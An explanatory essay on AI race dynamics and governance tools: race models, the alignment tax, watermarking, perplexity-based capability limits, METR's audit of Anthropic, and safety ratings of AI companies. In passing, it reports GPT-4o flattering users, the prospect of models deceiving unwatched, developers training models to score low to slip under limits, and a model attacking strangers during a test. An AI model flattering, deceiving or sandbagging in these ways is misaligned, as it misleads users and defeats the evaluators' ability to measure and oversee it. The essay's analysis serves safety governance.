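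The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose enmity is 1 and every team knows all the teams' capabilities. The leading team then chooses a safety level equal to its lead. If it is 0.3 ahead, it chooses 0.3, because at any higher level the second team could drop its precautions and overtake it. The leader then wins, with a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

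With enmity at 1 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More knowledge makes the two-team race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing about either team's capability can't tell whether cutting a corner would win the race, so it has less reason to cut one. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, but it wins only if its rival is weaker. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take big risks if they are close in capability.

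Extra teams raise the risk in this model and in a newer one. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that adding firms shifts resources from safety towards speed. Firms may even race when they expect the result to be bad for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

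The finding about knowledge is less secure because it depends on the highest score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two countries. The countries compete less if they discover a wide gap between them, but cut corners on safety if they discover they are close. On balance, public knowledge made the race safer than private knowledge, unless a small lead was nearly enough to decide the winner. A law that makes companies disclose what their models can do could therefore make a race either safer or more dangerous.

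Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases, though four chosen examples can't test it. In one, the US Air Force wrongly believed in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

### Better technique in a race

Robert Trager and other researchers also built a model of what happens after a breakthrough in safety. Each company chooses between safety and performance, and the breakthrough lets it have more of both. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that companies may use the improvement to beat their rivals, which can cancel the whole benefit. But the group considers it "highly unlikely" that the risk would end up higher than before, because that would require restrictive assumptions.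 If companies are already at the highest performance they can practically reach, a safety improvement always reduces the risk. A small breakthrough may therefore do the most good among companies that weren't being careful.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the benefit of better safety techniques is lost when companies respond by racing faster. It models three companies racing through 18 months of very rapid progress, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive and nobody sped up, the risk would fall to 63%. But in the model, the companies raise the share of computing power they devote to stronger models from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk, so most of the benefit remained.

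In the same model, a shared speed limit appears far more powerful. The limit that is best for the three companies together cuts the risk to 6%, but it stretches the 18 months to 69 and almost stops work on stronger models. A limit that delays progress by no more than a year still leaves the risk at 47%. A company that adopts the strict limit alone achieves only 27% of the reduction, because its rivals slow down much less.

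In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord could make development safer but wouldn't slow the race.

All these percentages depend on a judgment about how dangerous AI is and a guess about how quickly safety research helps, so the direction of the results is more believable than their size. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which uses a similar approach, acknowledges that nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes.

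Better safety research might help companies hold back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other and can pause or resume at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of it. Faster safety research makes it easier for the firms to hold back together, although they may still race no matter how fast it advances. A technique that only made getting ahead less dangerous would make holding back together harder, because the firms would have less to fear. If that danger is low enough, they always race.

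Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Secrecy looks better in *Racing to the Precipice*, probably because the teams there make one choice and can't respond to each other afterwards, whereas AI companies respond to each other all the time.

### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them. In each round, a player chose safe development, which advanced one step, or unsafe development, which advanced one and a half steps and paid more. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but the winner's chance of losing everything rose with how often they had chosen unsafe development. The maximum chance was 10%, 60%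 or 90%, depending on the group.

People were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, although they should have been if they weighed danger against speed as the small model assumes. Their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either. This is mildly good news for engineers, because if developers hardly notice how dangerous speed is, a technique that makes it less dangerous won't tempt them to go much faster.

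Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so, and being behind also seemed to encourage it. These patterns need confirming, because the researchers looked for them only after their planned tests had found nothing. The game also left out shared harm, the most important feature of the race models, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. And people playing a short online game may not behave like executives who run AI companies.

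### Making safety cheaper

Engineers have a good answer to the race models. Developers skip precautions that add expense, cause delays or reduce performance, so a technique that lessens these burdens gives developers less reason to skip them, and no legislature has to act. Alignment researchers call the burdens a developer accepts to make a system safer the alignment tax. The EA Forum's entry on the term credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing between getting developers to accept the tax, by persuading or coordinating them, and reducing it.

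*Racing to the Precipice* supports this answer. In its model, each point of safety lowers a team's score by one point. A technique that halved this loss would have the same effect as doubling μ, the range of capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and public capabilities, doubling μ from 1 to 2 cuts the risk from 67% to 42%. If nobody knew anyone's capabilities, the same doubling would cut the risk from 50% to zero. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards kinds of AI in which recklessness gains a team little.

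The best real example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training rewards the first model for answers that the second rates highly. OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3, which continued whatever text a user typed, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions.

Jan Leike, who later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, guessed in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that developing InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. The work took about nine months the first time and about three months later on. An early version did worse on some standard tests, but mixing some of the original training text back in mostly fixed this. Most customers preferred the result anyway. In one comparison, people preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original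 GPT-3 with 175 billion. For most uses, the alignment tax on performance was therefore negative, and other companies adopted similar training without any law requiring it.

But many safety measures make a product worse. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator whose safeguards hindered some legitimate uses. Competitors with fewer safeguards spread more widely, though they differed in other ways too. He thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, and that companies there can't accept a significant tax unless somebody enforces the same standards on all of them. Leike, a leading technical researcher, was therefore conceding that engineers need rules for whatever part of the tax they can't remove.

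RLHF also spread because it pleased customers, but a model that pleases customers isn't necessarily safe. When OpenAI added users' thumbs-up ratings to its training signals in 2025, GPT-4o learned to flatter people. Customers can see whether a chatbot follows instructions, but they can't easily see whether it would deceive them when nobody was checking. A technique that prevented such deception might add very little revenue, even if it mattered much more than RLHF.

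A safety method that improves the product can also increase the reward for rushing. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the computer scientist David Krueger calls this the "ditch of danger". Companies have no reason to deploy a badly aligned system that does nothing useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes worth a lot of money before it becomes trustworthy, and most of the remaining risk falls on other people. In the small model, b rises and k falls, and both changes push the developer to go faster.

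Safety techniques that require less sacrifice are still worth having, particularly where a developer is already going as fast as it can. Such a developer can't use the improvement to go faster, so better technique alone would reduce the risk. But it is also the developer least likely to give up anything for safety, so either the technique would have to require almost no sacrifice or somebody would have to make the developer use it.

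## Technical work that makes rules enforceable

A rule that requires developers to use a safety technique can be enforced only if someone can tell whether they are using it. The 55 mile per hour speed limit worked partly because drivers had speedometers and the police had radar. Similarly, officials can't fairly enforce a law against releasing dangerous AI models until somebody can test a model for danger. Engineers are therefore right that policy depends on technical work, but much of that work is measuring and checking AI systems rather than making them safe.

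Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, define technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". It can show officials where they need a rule, help them choose between possible rules, and help them enforce the one they choose. Reuel and colleagues divide the field into six abilities:

| Ability | What it lets people do | An unsolved problem |
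|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Find out what a system can do and how it affects society | Making tests reliable |
| Access | Study models and data without violating privacy | Letting outsiders examine private models |
| Verification | Check a developer's claims | Proving where a chip is and what it is computing |
| Security | Prevent theft, tampering and unauthorised use | Building chips that resist tampering |
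| Operationalisation | Turn laws and principles into technical requirements | Writing precise standards |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Follow how AI and its effects are changing | Predicting future developments |

### Tests, watermarks and chips

Many proposed rules apply only once a model can do something dangerous, so they need accurate tests. Open Philanthropy warned in a call for research that capability evaluations were "not on track" for this role. One reason is that a test stops being useful once models score near its maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the highest legitimate score is around 93%, and no model could legitimately trigger a law with a threshold of 95%.

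Watermarking, which helps people verify that a text came from an AI, is popular with policymakers. In one common method, a secret key determines which half of the model's vocabulary is favoured at each step, and the model picks favoured tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. Anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. In 200 tokens of human writing, about 100 would be favoured by chance, give or take 7, so a count of 140 is overwhelming evidence of a watermark. But if someone paraphrases the text and the count falls to 110, chance could easily explain it, so a law requiring watermarks would work best on people who don't try to remove them. Reuel and colleagues doubt that current methods can do what policymakers want.

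Export controls on chips, and any treaty that limits training, depend on knowing where the chips are. An inspector could check a chip's location by sending it a message that can only be answered with a secret key stored inside it, then timing the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, and the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer without copying the key, so verification also needs tamper-resistant hardware. A location check wouldn't show what the chip was computing. Reuel and colleagues also warn that governments could use monitoring hardware to spy on people with legitimate uses for their chips.

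### Perplexity as a speed limit

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they wanted developers to agree on the limits and have safeguards ready before each increase in capability. The measure they suggested was perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use perplexity to compare their models.

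To calculate it, testers give the model a text it has not seen in training. At each position they record p, the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

If the model gives the right token a probability of 1/4 every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Giving it 1/2 half the time and 1/8 the other half also produces a perplexity of 4. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. They measure it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

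*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2. He wants developers to commit to limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross a limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

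Unlike a compute threshold, perplexity reflects better methods as well as bigger computers. OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The sample was small, though, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact.

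But Altman and Brockman wanted to limit AI's ability relative to people, and perplexity doesn't measure that. Language models became better than people at predicting the next token years ago, when they were still much worse at most other work. Pachocki admits he doesn't know which abilities will appear at a loss of 0.7. Somebody would still have to judge what loss corresponds to too much power over people.

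#### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he gave three objections to basing a limit on loss.

He argued that loss doesn't capture much of what makes models capable, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

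| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Pachocki had acknowledged this weakness, which is one reason he asked for other measurements too. All four models date from 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's pretraining was improving slowly. Loss is now falling fast, so a limit would restrain more of the progress. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think further training may already be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, the limit would come too late to prevent one.

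Kaplan also thinks a developer could make its model's loss look worse while barely reducing the model's capability. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. A developer could also do this more subtly. Suppose a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/2, so its perplexity is 2. If its developer trains it to give one common token, such as a punctuation mark that makes up 1% of the text, a probability of 10⁻³⁰, its perplexity rises to about 4, but it predicts the other 99% of the text as well as before.

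Companies normally want their models to score high on tests, but a limit based on almost any capability test would give them a reason to want low scores, which are easy to produce on purpose. To detect this, auditors would have to read the training code and try to train hidden abilities back into the model.

Differences between companies can distort perplexity figures even if nobody cheats. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does. If a model gives a whole word a probability of 1/16, its perplexity on that word is 16 if the word is one token. If the word is two tokens with probabilities of 1/4 each, the perplexity is 4, although the model has predicted the word equally well. Measuring per letter on a shared text would mostly fix this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily provide the text.

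Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that he considers reinforcement learning more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has several thousand reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The flattery in one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o also came from reinforcement learning. A company could therefore obey the limit and end up with a less safe model.

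Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, because developers could start with an imperfect standard and improve it. They worry more that researchers would keep inventing better methods while the limit was in force, and that capabilities could then jump when it was lifted or a company broke it. They would therefore restrict research into those methods too.

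Kaplan would also track the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but harder to measure.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent eleven weeks trying to measure how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and took no payment for the work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

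METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main benchmark gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. If a law had taken effect once the pace of progress doubled, even METR, with its rare access, could not have said confidently whether the law applied to Anthropic.

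Their access was still valuable. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document. It thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

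METR (2026) reviewed the February edition of the same report and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR thought the report's evidence was inadequate, although other evidence persuaded it that the conclusion was right. A company can easily make such a mistake when it evaluates itself, and few outsiders would have the data to notice.

METR was allowed to see more than it could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said the missing details could speed up other developers. That is plausible, since rivals would want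 to copy whatever made Anthropic's research faster, and publishing it could worsen the race between developers.

Readers have to trust METR's judgment without seeing most of the evidence behind it. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might well have reached different conclusions. A regulator with the legal right to see everything could check the evidence without publishing it and act on what it found. METR had no legal right to enter Anthropic and no power to stop a training run.

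More companies are giving outside evaluators access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an earlier study that used internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to host evaluators from several organisations and let them monitor how much research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The companies can end these arrangements whenever they want.

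### The AI Safety Index

Outsiders can also grade companies, relying mostly on what the companies publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts graded each company from A to F in each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

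The governance and accountability grade covers a company's structure and mandate, the openness and quality of its whistleblowing policy, and its record on letting employees report problems.

| Company | Governance and accountability | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| Z.ai | F | D- |
| xAI | F | F |
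| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The index's recommendations are more informative than its letter grades. It calls on OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without executives' agreement. Boeing's engineers similarly lacked the authority to require a repair to MCAS. Meta had a reasonable written whistleblowing policy but undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company.

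The grades measure practices, and good practices don't guarantee a safe model. Anthropic had the best governance grade, and weeks later its Mythos 5 model attacked strangers during a test. The index also favours companies that publish their policies, which partly explains Chinese companies' low grades. DeepSeek has since published a risk policy. The grades also depend partly on whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute itself organised. The institute keeps the seven experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much they disagreed.

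### How rules create demand for technique

Five of the companies, including Anthropic and xAI, published fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, shows how a law can have this effect without prescribing any particular test. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they would do about it. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation.

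A company that has to publish a danger threshold needs a way to tell when a model reaches it, which gives its technical staff a good argument for a larger testing budget. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. This should encourage better monitoring, but it also gives companies a reason to monitor their models less closely, since they would discover fewer incidents to report.

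The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does more to create work for outside testers. Developers can choose to sign it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories with the most powerful models promise to have independent evaluators test each one, unless the model is no riskier than one already found safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The second exception weakens this commitment when testers are scarce, but the commitment also creates demand for testers, which should increase their supply.

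Hiring enough testers might cost less than people assume. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Repeating it every quarter at all nine companies in the index would take about 1,000 person-weeks a year, or about 20 full-time staff. That would cover only one danger, and few people have the necessary skills, but the leading AI companies could easily afford it.

Technical progress can also make a rule miss what it was meant to cover. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. They therefore seem to fall below California's threshold for individual models, even though the law was written for companies like Anthropic.

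A common objection to measurable duties is that they crowd out the ones that matter. Staff have limited time, and a company that can be fined for a missing document but not for poor judgment will take more care over documents. Amodei raised this worry when discussing SB 1047. In one example from the index, xAI has published danger thresholds, but the reviewers found no procedure linking a breach to a decision about release.

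Crowding out can only happen at a company that would otherwise do worthwhile safety work, however, and the reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The objection is therefore weaker for careless companies, which most need a rule, than for careful ones, which might have used the time better. Legislators can reduce the problem by adding a general duty that doesn't depend on any one measurement. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, for example, could have covered a danger that nobody had thought to test for, but SB 53 has no such duty.
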